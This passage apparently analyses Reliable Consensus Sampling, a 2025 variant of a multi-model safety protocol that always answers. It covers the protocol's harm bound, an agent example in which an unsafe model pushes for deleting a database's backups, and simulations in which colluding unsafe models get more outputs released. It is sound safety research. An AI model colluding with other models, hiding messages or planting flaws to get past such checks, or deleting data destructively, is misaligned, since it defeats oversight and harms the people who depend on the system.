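*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that Consensus Sampling abstains too often to be useful and proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always answers. The first R rounds are the same as in Consensus Sampling. If they all end in rejection, the system chooses among the rejected outputs in a "trace phase". It keeps the outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it releases the output with the largest sum.

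The price is an extra term in the bound. The probability of harm is now at most

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the trace phase releases a harmful output. The paper calls the extra term negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. It is small only if R is much larger than 1/Z, however. In the example with R = 10 and Z = 0.3, the first term is 0.1% and the second can be as high as 2.8%.

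The rule for choosing among rejected outputs can also favour the unsafe model. In the disk example with three models, the rule compares commands by the highest probability any model assigns them, which is 90% for deleting the backups and at most 59% for the others. If the system allows two rounds and rejects both commands, it runs the deletion if either command was the deletion. Overall, it destroys the backups in about 22% of cases, compared with 1.5% for ordinary Consensus Sampling, which would abstain in 25%. More rounds make the trace phase rarer and reduce this difference.

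The paper's results also show that when the models abstain less, both safe and unsafe answers increase. These results come from simulations in which the researchers created unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of safe ones. A response counts as safe if it comes from a safe model, whatever its content. The unsafe shares below are 100% minus the shares of safe responses and abstentions.

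| Setting and method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, Consensus Sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority, reliable variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models, Consensus Sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, reliable variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The variant gives far more safe answers, and a larger share of its answers are safe. But the share of all requests that end with an unsafe model's output roughly doubles in both settings. For a chatbot, that increase may be acceptable in exchange for answering every question. The original method is better for the disk agent, because calling an administrator is a minor inconvenience compared with losing the database.

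A feedback step can lower the risk over time. When someone later finds that a released output was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that output the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks. In the simulations, this identified an unsafe model about 90% of the time. The step relies on someone noticing the harm, which is difficult with hidden messages and planted flaws, the dangers Kalai and colleagues designed the original method to address.
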